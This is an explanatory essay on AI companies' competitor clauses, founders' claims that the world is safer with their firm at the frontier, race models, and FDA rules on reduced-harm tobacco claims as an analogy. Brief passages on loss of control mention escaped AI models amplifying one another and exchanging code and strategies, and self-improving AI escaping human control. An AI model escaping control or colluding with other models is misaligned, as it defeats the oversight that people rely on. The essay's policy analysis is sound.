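Companies also have a motive to make these mistakes, because safeguards take time and money. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own protections and underrate a rival's, especially under competitive pressure. Joint testing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise, gives a firmer basis for comparison. But the two companies switched off some safeguards for those tests, so the results could show much more about how the models behaved than about how well each company protected them.

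### When the total stays level

Even if the company has judged its rival correctly, the total risk stays level only under certain conditions. For deliberate misuse, attackers would have to know that the rival's model has weaker safeguards, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

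How much a company's safeguards matter depends on what attackers know. Suppose companies A and B offer equally capable models, and 100 people a year seek a chatbot's help with a weapon. A's safeguards stop 99% of those who try its model, and B's stop 50%. If all 100 know about B and go there, 50 get help whatever A does, so A is right that its own safeguards make no difference.

But suppose only 20 people know about B and the other 80 try A. About 11 people get help, ten of them from B. If A then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop 60% of attempts, they are still better than B's, but 32 of the 80 people who try A get help and the total rises to 42. Company A still meets OpenAI's condition of staying more protective than its rival, but nearly four times as many people get help.

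Switching is not always easy either. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weight model, even one with no safeguards. An attacker may also get further by combining two models, such as one that is better at chemistry and another that is better at planning, than by using either alone. A company that matches its rival's weak safeguards could therefore supply abilities that the rival's model lacks.

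A company would also need to decide how large an increase in risk is "meaningful" (OpenAI's word) or more than "small" (the word in Anthropic's old clause), and neither company gave a number. Measuring the increase would be even harder. According to thezvi, the estimates in Anthropic's August report for a catastrophe from novel biological weapons ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom, so a change that doubled the risk could easily go unnoticed.

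Accidents are a simpler case, because the people they harm did not go looking for the most dangerous model. The existence of a worse chatbot does not make a company's own users any safer. Suppose company A's chatbot seriously harms one user per million conversations and its rival's harms four. If A has five million conversations and the rival has one million, the two chatbots harm nine users in total. If A then relaxes its safeguards until its rate reaches three per million, it is still safer than its rival, but the total rises to 19.

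The argument is weakest for loss of control, because each poorly controlled model that might escape is a separate source of danger. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models could make matters worse by amplifying one another's behaviour or exchanging code and strategies. The argument is stronger for theft of a model's weights. If thieves can legally download an equally capable model, guarding a second one closely achieves little. Google DeepMind's clause on security describes this situation.

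### How small shares add up

Suppose each developer's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of everyone else's. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99² ≈ 2.0% with two developers, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6% with ten.

If any one of the ten dropped out, the chance would still be about 8.6%. Each company therefore adds less than one percentage point, which it can call small, even though together they impose a risk of nearly one in ten. If each company's 1% risk were annual, the chance over ten years would be about 63%. The test Anthropic set itself in February addresses this problem, because a company that asked what would happen if all ten developers were like it would get 9.6%, not 0.9%.

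The risks might not be independent. If all ten models shared a hidden flaw and would fail together, the total risk of catastrophe would be only 1%. But removing any one company would not reduce that risk, so each could claim that its marginal risk was zero, even though the ten together created the 1% risk.

Competitor clauses can also increase the individual risks. If one developer abandons a safeguard, others may invoke their clauses and do the same, so that the least responsible company sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI says its promise to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid such a race to the bottom. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that competition can also encourage safety, since a company known for it may attract customers and staff more easily. But they think standards could still fall rapidly unless a government or regulator can step in.

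Courts have faced this kind of argument before, in cases where several companies contributed to the same injury. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends a career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway from exposure at the other four. The usual legal test asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, so every owner might escape liability. Some jurisdictions set that test aside in such cases and hold each company liable.

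The analogy fits best where several models contribute to one person's injury, for instance when a harasser uses more than one to make sexual images of someone without consent. It fits less well where one model caused the harm and the others could have caused it but did not. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, but they point out that a company that relaxes its safeguards would also struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm, because it had already recognised the risk and guarded against it. OpenAI has promised to announce any such change publicly, so a claimant would have ready evidence of it.

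## Claims that the world is safer with this company at the frontier

A frontier claim compares the real world with one in which the company never existed. Dario Amodei made such a claim in November 2026, when he recalled why he and his colleagues had started Anthropic. He wrote that by building AI carefully and getting others to do the same, the company could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Other founders have said similar things about their own companies, often with one another in mind.

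### How founders used the argument against one another

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind the year before. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI with several others that December.

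The founders' emails became public partly through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Musk worried more about DeepMind's power than about its safety practices. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

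A month earlier, a correspondent had warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as powerful AI got closer, but that in the meantime sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment.

By September 2017 Musk's colleagues had the same worry about him as about DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. In an email reprinted in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people can). But they objected that Musk wanted "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 and founded xAI in 2023 (Legum, 2026,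 *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He argued that an AI built to understand the universe would be safer than its rivals because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

Anthropic's founders made this argument about OpenAI. Former employees told Nolan that the founders did not trust OpenAI's leaders to control such a powerful technology, though some said that personal conflict between Altman and Amodei also played a part. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure would not affect its safety work.

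American companies also make the argument about China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Huamani (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing fiercely with each other while both try to outpace Chinese developers. But this argument can't justify any one American company's place at the frontier. If Google and OpenAI would have kept the United States ahead without Anthropic, Anthropic gets no credit for the lead.

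### Which of these claims can be true together

Some of these claims can be true together because they were made at different times. OpenAI might have been a safer leader than Google in 2015, and Anthropic a safer one than OpenAI in 2021. But if OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each say today that they would be the safest company to lead, at least two of them are wrong. The founders of all three may be sincere, so sincerity is poor evidence that a company's claim is true.

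A founder who claims only that the company's presence at the frontier makes the world safer doesn't contradict rivals who say the same of their own companies. If Anthropic and Google each push the rest of the industry towards better testing, the world might be worse off without either. But the founder would need evidence of the company's effect on others, which is harder to show than its own good conduct.

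The companies the founders feared are still at the frontier, DeepMind eleven years after Altman's email and OpenAI five years after Anthropic's founders left. So far, each new company has competed with the one it was supposed to improve on but has not replaced it.

### Anthropic's case for itself

Anthropic has explained its reasons more fully than its rivals. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that AI's impact might match that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and could begin within a decade, and that the company was not confident it would go well. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers and some remedies appear only in them. Matuschak, in his published notes *Anthropic*, found this argument unpersuasive. He objected that it ignored the large incentives to go faster that founders, funders and staff would face,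 and that it did not explain why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report addressed the second objection by listing three benefits of operating at the frontier. The company can put extra effort into especially useful applications, such as medicine. It can work out how to make safety practices cheap enough for a competitive company, so that rivals adopt them and legislators consider them practical. It can also tell the public and governments what advanced models do, more credibly than an outsider could.

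Some of Anthropic's examples are more relevant to preventing catastrophe than others. It gives nonprofits discounts of 70–75%, and more than 10,000 scientists used its research connectors in one 28-day period. These are benefits, but they don't make a disaster less likely. Its published methods for resisting jailbreaks and its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, are more relevant. Anthropic did not estimate how much any of this reduced risk, or how much of the work the same people could have done elsewhere.

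Outside bodies such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute also inform the public, but they depend on the companies for access. The Financial Times reported that the UK institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An insider's knowledge is valuable partly because companies let outsiders see so little.

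Anthropic wrote that it did not want to preserve its position at the frontier "at all costs". It expected its case for staying there to matter more as the risks from its models rose. While the risks were low, modest benefits justified continuing. At higher risks, Anthropic would need evidence for four premises: that powerful AI is coming anyway, that the company is safer than whoever would replace it, that others copy its good practices, and that it doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel the gain.

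### Whether powerful AI would come anyway

Anthropic's early history suggests that one company can't hold the technology back. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research without releasing it, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and a commercial race began. Chinese developers are now close behind American ones, so one company's withdrawal would probably achieve even less today.

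But the premise is often taken to mean that nobody can change when powerful AI arrives or how carefully people build it. Karpf argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, since regulation shapes what companies find profitable. Amodei partly agrees. He thinks a halt is infeasible but has proposed that democratic governments and companies limit the pace together and then seek an agreement with China. If that could work, people can still influence when powerful AI arrives.

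Believing that rivals will carry on regardless can help to make it true. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, quotes Jacob Coxon on the mood inside Anthropic before Coxon resigned. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own part of it safe. If the staff of every company reason like this, every company's rivals will carry on. Bengio also recalls the American offer of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Rivals may therefore fail to coordinate even when they have good reasons for wanting to.

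### Whether the company is safer than its replacement

Anthropic scored only slightly higher than OpenAI in ratings, and the two tied on preparing for the worst outcomes. Anthropic's break-ins were less severe than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) attributes that difference partly to luck and says competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

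The comparison also depends on what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might have kept seven senior people who cared about safety, and perhaps some of the researchers who later joined them, and it might be safer than it is today. But the founders left because they were losing arguments with OpenAI's leaders, so they might have changed little by staying. Nobody can test this, but anyone who uses today's OpenAI for the comparison is assuming that the founders' departure did not make OpenAI less safe.

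### Whether rivals copy its practices

In Amodei's account of the "race to the top", when a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in a field where talent is scarce, but Amodei gives no examples or counts, and a rival may adopt a practice for other reasons.

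Safety frameworks are the best evidence that AI companies copy each other's safety practices. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. By the end of 2025, at least twelve companies had one. But METR had helped to develop the idea and promoted it to the industry, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise to publish such frameworks. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing that a company could work under one, but we don't know how many the other companies would have written without Anthropic's example.

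A more recent case also favours Anthropic. In September 2026 it committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as its employees. The White House accord that month advocated similar steps across the industry, and Karpf notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's wider plan.

Companies can copy weaker practices too. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception for reckless competitors in its policy, and OpenAI added its competitor clause six months later. The timing does not prove that OpenAI copied Anthropic. But if rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to adopt its safeguards, they will also notice when it drops one, as it did with its promise to pause.

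### Whether its releases speed rivals up

OpenAI's founders intended it as a safer alternative to Google, but it was soon competing with Google for staff and results. On the day it launched, Altman told Musk that Google's DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later recorded a raise of $100,000 each, on salaries of $175,000. Within three months, Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months to show that it was "for real".

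In its February report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models and commercial success might be speeding up rivals, and called these effects "meaningful caveats" to its finding that the risks were low. The same month, it accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the accusation is right, Anthropic has unwillingly helped Chinese developers catch up, even though it says it must stay ahead of China.

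Anthropic doesn't accept that faster progress is always worse. It might preserve democracies' lead, or bring powerful AI while developers still use today's training methods, which Anthropic considers less likely than some others to produce dangerous goals. It might also bring powerful AI before computing hardware is abundant enough to make a sudden acceleration even faster. However, rapid progress leaves researchers less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and governments less time to prepare.

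Amodei's later essays give more weight to the second group of reasons. In September he argued that having an extra year or two to make models safe before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. If so, a company that has brought those levels a year closer has done considerable harm. In November he acknowledged a "real tension" because a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field.

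### Working the sum

A simple calculation shows how the premises combine. Suppose that without the company, a rival builds the first very powerful AI and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. With the company, there is a 30% chance that it leads, at a risk of 6%, and a 70% chance that a rival leads at 10%. The risk is then

0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 10% = 8.8%.

The company appears to have removed 1.2 percentage points of risk. But if its entry also makes everyone hurry and raises both risks by the same proportion, the gain disappears once that rise exceeds 10 ÷ 8.8 − 1, or about 14%. The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

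| Assumption changed | Risk without the company | Risk with it, before any speed-up | Rise that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8.8% | 14% |
| The company's risk when it leads is 9%, not 6% | 10% | 9.7% | 3% |
| Its chance of leading is 60%, not 30% | 10% | 7.6% | 32% |
| Rivals copy its practices, which cuts their risk to 9% | 10% | 8.1% | 23% |
| Its founders would have cut a rival's risk to 9% by staying there | 9% | 8.8% | 2% |

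If losing a year of preparation raises the risk by a quarter, for example from 8% to 10%, then the 14% corresponds to about seven months. A company that brings powerful AI forward by that much has cancelled its benefit. The assumptions are also linked, because a company can improve its chance of leading by building faster, but that makes its rivals hurry more. Karpf wrote in September that Anthropic was winning the race, so its chance of leading may now be well above 30%, and the pressure it puts on others has probably grown too.

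The sum assumes that only the leader can cause the catastrophe. That may fit a single superintelligence that takes over, but not an engineered pandemic, which could come from any company's model. If the rival has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the company independently has 6%, the risk with both is

1 − 0.90 × 0.94 = 15.4%.

To bring the total back to 10%, the company would have to cut its rival's risk to about 4.3%, less than half of what it was.

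### What a race does to safety

The sum treats each company's level of care as fixed, but companies may take less care when others are close behind. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.

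How much a team minds losing is called its enmity, *e*, also between 0 and 1. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 in a disaster. Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*. To win, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its expected score. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*) × *s*. It will therefore overtake unless

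(1 − *e*) × *s* ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* ÷ *e*.

The highest safety level at which the leader can still win is thus its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5 and teams at capabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, the leader can win with a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a newcomer enters at 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the newcomer enters at 1.3 instead, it leads by 0.5 and can be completely safe. In this version of the model, a newcomer makes the world safer only if it gets further ahead of the field than the old leader was. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead follows the same logic.

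Enmity matters as much as the lead. With the original two teams, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of disaster from 20% to 60%. A founder who tells his staff that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, as Musk did with DeepMind, raises enmity. A company that makes the frontier claim can therefore increase the danger it warns about.

The model leaves out two things the claim relies on. It treats every team as equally good at turning effort into safety, whereas Anthropic says it is better at this than others. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down, whereas Amodei thinks it attracts staff and customers. There is little evidence on either point, but anyone who accepts the frontier claim needs some reason to think a newcomer's skill outweighs the pressure it adds.

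### "If I don't, someone else will"

The excuse is much older than AI. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined it in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees it would be better if nobody did this work, but says someone equally able will do it if he refuses. Glover judged actions mainly by their results, so he accepted that the excuse might sometimes be sound. But he thought people who use it tend to overlook side effects, such as a refusal's influence on others.

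Glover also showed that harm does not disappear when many people share in causing it. In his example, a hundred bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit now makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but the whole village goes hungry again. Ten AI companies that each shorten the time for preparation by a few weeks are in much the same position.

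In 1973 Bernard Williams, another philosopher, described a case closer to the frontier claim. George, a chemist who needs work, can take a job in a weapons laboratory. If he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. George would slow the work by accepting, because he would fill an existing post. A founder who starts a second laboratory leaves the first one's posts open for others to fill. So the founder can use George's defence only if the new laboratory takes enough staff, money or customers from the old one to slow it down.

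Some people reject the calculation. Glover discussed a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person should refuse to take part in a lie even if the lie comes to dominate the world. Someone who applies this to dangerous AI would refuse to build it even if the calculation supported the company's case for building it.

### The best case for taking part

Amodei's best argument is that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, since developers decide how carefully to train a model, how closely to examine it and whether to hold it back. He also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly, which would make a careful company useful even if it never leads. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, and that it has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

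Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop safety frameworks and now works at Anthropic, makes a more practical argument. Researchers may be unable for years to show convincingly whether a model's risks are low or high. Nine months after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, for instance, it still lacked compelling evidence either way. Karnofsky thinks that if a careful company stopped during such a period, people would probably see it as a false alarm, and rivals would carry on. He prefers many modest reductions in risk to one dramatic refusal. He is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a personal interest, but his point about uncertain evidence does not depend on it.

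Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. He explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design Claude's character, which he thought might be the most useful work he could do. He supported restraint in building more capable AI and acknowledged that owning shares in the company might distort his judgement. His argument resembles George's, because Anthropic would exist without him. He could therefore be right to work there even if founding the company made the world less safe.

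### The best case against

The Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, just before Anthropic's share sale. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its commitment to pause, and lobbied to weaken safety bills.

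The signatories range from Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, to Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. They would be unlikely to agree on who should replace Anthropic at the frontier, and the statement names nobody, so it doesn't refute the claim that Anthropic is better than the alternative. It is stronger as a warning about motives. In a statement that Constantin quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, warned of a company persuading itself that everyone benefits if it dominates. A company that believes this will find reasons to continue whatever the evidence.

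Bengio asks safety-minded staff to leave AI companies. In his open letter of 8 October 2026, he rejects both the argument that America must beat China and each American company's belief that only it would use powerful AI morally. He thinks no company in either country is ready to build such AI safely. Even so, one company may be less dangerous than its rivals. But Bengio also offers researchers an alternative to working for the most careful company. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

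Bengio concedes that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. If the most careful people leave and the company carries on, its models may become more dangerous. His advice to leave would reduce risk only if their departure slowed the company, moved governments to act, or helped safer projects enough to offset that danger. He also has an interest in their leaving, because LawZero needs the researchers he is addressing.

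Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan about the "race to the top", which restated the company's aim without answering the charges. The company has been more specific about its lobbying. After its draft of a federal AI bill leaked in October, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted and that some ideas, including Amodei's on pace, were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026) was not satisfied. He argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators would treat a company's draft as what it was asking for.

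Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests a test that doesn't require knowing what would happen without the company. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that others would build it less safely, but he is sure that anyone who does so must try everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Amodei's November proposals for legislation, which include speed limits on self-improving AI, count in Anthropic's favour, but the October draft counts against it because that was the text Anthropic had actually sent to congressional offices.

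## How tobacco regulators treat claims of lower harm

Tobacco companies used to sell some cigarettes by claiming they were safer than others. American law now forbids companies to suggest that one tobacco product is less harmful than another until a regulator has approved the claim. Congress made the rule strict because "light" cigarettes had done well in laboratory tests but were no safer for smokers.

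### Why "light" cigarettes misled smokers

From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising in the United States, reported how much tar and nicotine each brand's smoke contained. The figures came from a machine that took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute. Manufacturers could lower the figures by putting rings of tiny holes in the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke.

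People smoke differently from the machine. Smokers want a certain amount of nicotine, so when each puff supplied less, they inhaled more deeply, puffed more often or smoked more cigarettes. Many also covered the holes with their lips or fingers, usually without knowing the holes were there. A machine that takes eight puffs of 35 millilitres draws 280 millilitres of smoke. A smoker who takes twelve puffs of 50 millilitres from the same cigarette draws 600 millilitres, more than twice as much, even with the holes open.

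The published tar figures accurately measured what a smoking machine drew from a cigarette, but not what smokers inhaled. In 2001 the National Cancer Institute, a government research body, reviewed the evidence and found no convincing sign that low-tar cigarettes had improved public health. These cigarettes could even do harm, because some smokers who might have quit switched to a "light" brand instead.

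In 1999 the US government sued the largest cigarette manufacturers under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime, and in August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against them. She found that they had known for decades that smokers compensated for weaker smoke and that "light" cigarettes offered no clear health benefit, but had marketed these cigarettes as less harmful to keep people smoking. Philip Morris's own researchers had reported in 1975 that Marlboro smokers took in no less smoke when they smoked Marlboro Lights.

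Kessler barred the companies from using "light", "low tar" and similar words and ordered them to publish corrections. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009, but arguments over the wording of the corrections delayed the first ones until November 2017. By then smokers had been reading the original claims for more than 40 years, which is a good reason to check claims of lower harm before companies make them.

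### What section 911 requires

In the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009), Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco. The FDA's 2016 review of a *Modified Risk Tobacco Product (MRTP) Application* quotes Congress's finding that the only effective protection was to have the agency review tobacco products sold as less harmful "in advance of marketing".

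*Section 911 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* covers any label or advertisement that states or implies that a tobacco product is less harmful than another or contains less of some substance. It also covers the words "light", "mild" and "low", and anything else a manufacturer does through the media that would lead consumers to expect a lower risk. To make such a claim, a company must give the FDA all its research on the product's health effects, including unfavourable results. The FDA publishes the application, except for trade secrets, and consults a committee of outside scientists.

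A company can apply for either of two kinds of order.

| | Risk order | Exposure order |
|---|---|---|
| What the company may claim | The product lowers the risk of disease | The product contains less of a harmful substance, or exposes users to less of it |
| What it must show about users | The product significantly reduces harm and disease, as people actually use it | Exposure falls substantially, and later studies are reasonably likely to find a substantial fall in illness or death |
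| When it applies | The evidence on disease exists | Only long-term studies could supply that evidence |
| Time limit | A period that the FDA sets | Five years at most, renewable |

The exposure order lets a company tell smokers something useful before decades of health data exist. But the company must also test its advertising on consumers and show that they will not take "less exposure" to mean "less harm".

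Both orders also require a benefit to the population as a whole, including people who do not use tobacco. The FDA must consider whether smokers who would otherwise have quit will switch to the new product, whether non-users will take it up, and how it compares with approved medicines for quitting. After approval, the company must study how people use the product and understand the claim, and report the results every year.

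To discourage flattering baselines, the law also lets the FDA require a company to compare its product with a representative one, such as the average of the three leading brands, and to name it beside the claim. The agency must withdraw an order if the claim stops being true, for example because the products used for comparison have changed.

### General Snus: from "substantially lower risks" to six diseases

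Snus is moist ground tobacco that users place under the lip. In June 2014 the manufacturer Swedish Match asked the FDA to let it drop two of the warnings on its General brand, one about mouth cancer and the other about gum disease and tooth loss. It also wanted to replace the warning that snus is not a safe alternative to cigarettes with a statement that it presents "substantially lower risks to health than cigarettes".

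The agency's advisers split 4–4 on whether the evidence supported that statement. According to ESM Magazine's *Swedish Match Tobacco Snus Fails to Win Backing to Ease Warnings*, they mainly objected to the word "substantially".

In December 2016 the FDA denied the request to drop the warning about gum disease and tooth loss. It put off a final decision on the other two requests because the evidence did not support them as written, and invited the company to revise them. It explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Review* that removing a warning would imply that snus could not cause the disease. Snus contains chemicals that cause mouth cancer, and the latest study had found three times the usual risk among users. The proposed statement about cigarettes was too broad because snus might be much safer for the lungs but not much safer in pregnancy.

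Swedish Match submitted a narrower claim in 2018, and the FDA approved it in October 2019 but left all the warnings in place. The company could now advertise that "using General Snus instead of cigarettes puts you at a lower risk" of lung cancer, mouth cancer, stroke, heart disease, chronic bronchitis and emphysema.

The evidence came mostly from Sweden and Norway, where researchers had followed snus users for decades. The FDA set out the main results in its *Scientific Review of Modified Risk Tobacco Product Application (MRTPA)*. A relative risk of 1 means the same risk as for someone who uses no tobacco.

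| Disease | Relative risk, Swedish snus | Relative risk, cigarettes (men) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth cancer | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| Lung cancer | 0.8 | 23.3 |
| Heart disease | 1.0 | 2.8 under 65, 1.5 for older men |
| Stroke | 1.0 | 3.3 under 65, 1.6 for older men |

These are pooled results, and some individual findings were worse, including one analysis that found a 27% higher risk of fatal heart attacks among snus users. But even if snus tripled the risk of mouth cancer, that would be far below the elevenfold risk from smoking. The same evidence could therefore support the claim "lower risk than cigarettes" and rule out "does not cause mouth cancer".

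The words "instead of" could also mislead smokers into thinking that replacing one cigarette a day was enough. Swedish Match asked smokers how many cigarettes a day they could smoke alongside snus and still lower their risk of disease. Among older smokers, 44% of those who had seen the claim correctly answered zero, compared with 34% of those who had not. The FDA accepted this as adequate, although more than half of the older smokers who saw the claim did not give the right answer.

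### IQOS: less exposure, but no claim about disease

IQOS, a Philip Morris device, heats sticks of tobacco without burning them. When the company applied in 2016, IQOS had no record like that of snus. The company sought both kinds of order, according to the FDA's scientific review of the application.

In July 2020 the FDA granted Philip Morris only the exposure order for IQOS. The company could say that IQOS heats tobacco without burning it, that this greatly reduces the production of harmful chemicals, and that switching completely "significantly reduces your body's exposure" to them. The FDA refused to let it say that switching completely can reduce the risk of tobacco-related diseases or is less harmful than continuing to smoke. The agency's outside advisers had also recommended against marketing IQOS as a reduced-risk product, according to Tobacco Tactics' *PMI Promotion of IQOS Using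 FDA MRTP Order*.

*FDA does not rule that IQOS reduces tobacco-related harm*, a brief from the tobacco industry monitor STOP, quotes a passage in Philip Morris's own application acknowledging that nobody had demonstrated a lower risk of disease. STOP complained that the company claimed victory anyway. Consumers may easily miss the difference between less exposure and less disease, particularly if the company doesn't want to stress it.

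### Renewals, and the ZYN decision of 2026

The FDA has allowed few of these claims. By the end of June 2026, its list of *Modified Risk Granted Orders* covered five product ranges: General Snus, IQOS, a low-nicotine cigarette, a brand of snuff and ZYN nicotine pouches. The agency renewed the General Snus order in November 2024, extending it until 2032, according to NACS's *FDA Renews Authorization for Eight General Snus Products* (2024). It renewed the IQOS order in April 2026, again as an exposure order.

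ZYN pouches contain nicotine but no tobacco leaf. On 30 June 2026 the FDA let their maker, Swedish Match, advertise 20 varieties with the same six-disease claim it had approved for the company's snus. Nobody has yet done a long-term study of pouch users' health, so in its *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of MRTPAs* (2026) the agency relied on the Scandinavian snus studies. It reasoned that people use both products in the same way and that pouches contain even less of the harmful chemicals, with 36 of 42 at levels too low for the tests to measure. Applying the snus results to pouches is reasonable for lung disease, since pouch users inhale no smoke, but the evidence still comes from a different product.

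The evidence on behaviour was weaker. Swedish Match showed 3,450 people an advertisement with or without the claim, and the claim did not change how likely smokers were to say they would use ZYN. The FDA suggested that many of these smokers already used pouches, leaving little room for an increase. In an earlier ten-week study, the share of ZYN users who also smoked fell from 15.9% to 8.1%, but about half the participants dropped out and the company reported results only for those who stayed.

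The claim may also have unintentionally led some smokers to think ZYN carried a lower risk of lung cancer than approved quitting aids such as nicotine gum. Among smokers who saw the claim, 27% believed this, compared with 23% of those who did not see it. The company did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, some smokers mistook a comparison with cigarettes for a comparison with quitting aids.

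The American Cancer Society's campaigning arm, ACS CAN (2026), said the decision compromised the FDA's mission to protect public health, especially among young people. In 2025, 2.3% of American high school students used nicotine pouches, up from 1.4% in 2022, and ZYN was the most popular brand. The FDA (2026) set the orders to expire after five years and said it could withdraw them sooner if use by young people rose significantly.

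### Working the population test

Suppose smoking does one unit of harm to each smoker and a new product does 10% as much. If 100 smokers switch completely, they save 90 units. Each new user who would otherwise have used nothing adds 0.1 units, so 900 new users cancel the gain. If *r* is the product's harm as a share of a cigarette's, the number of new users who cancel the benefit from one switcher is

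(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

| Harm compared with a cigarette | New users who cancel one switcher |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 0.11 |

A much safer product can do good overall even if it attracts many new users, but a slightly safer one can do so only if it attracts very few. "Light" cigarettes were no safer than regular ones, so they had no benefit to offset the harm to smokers who would otherwise have quit.

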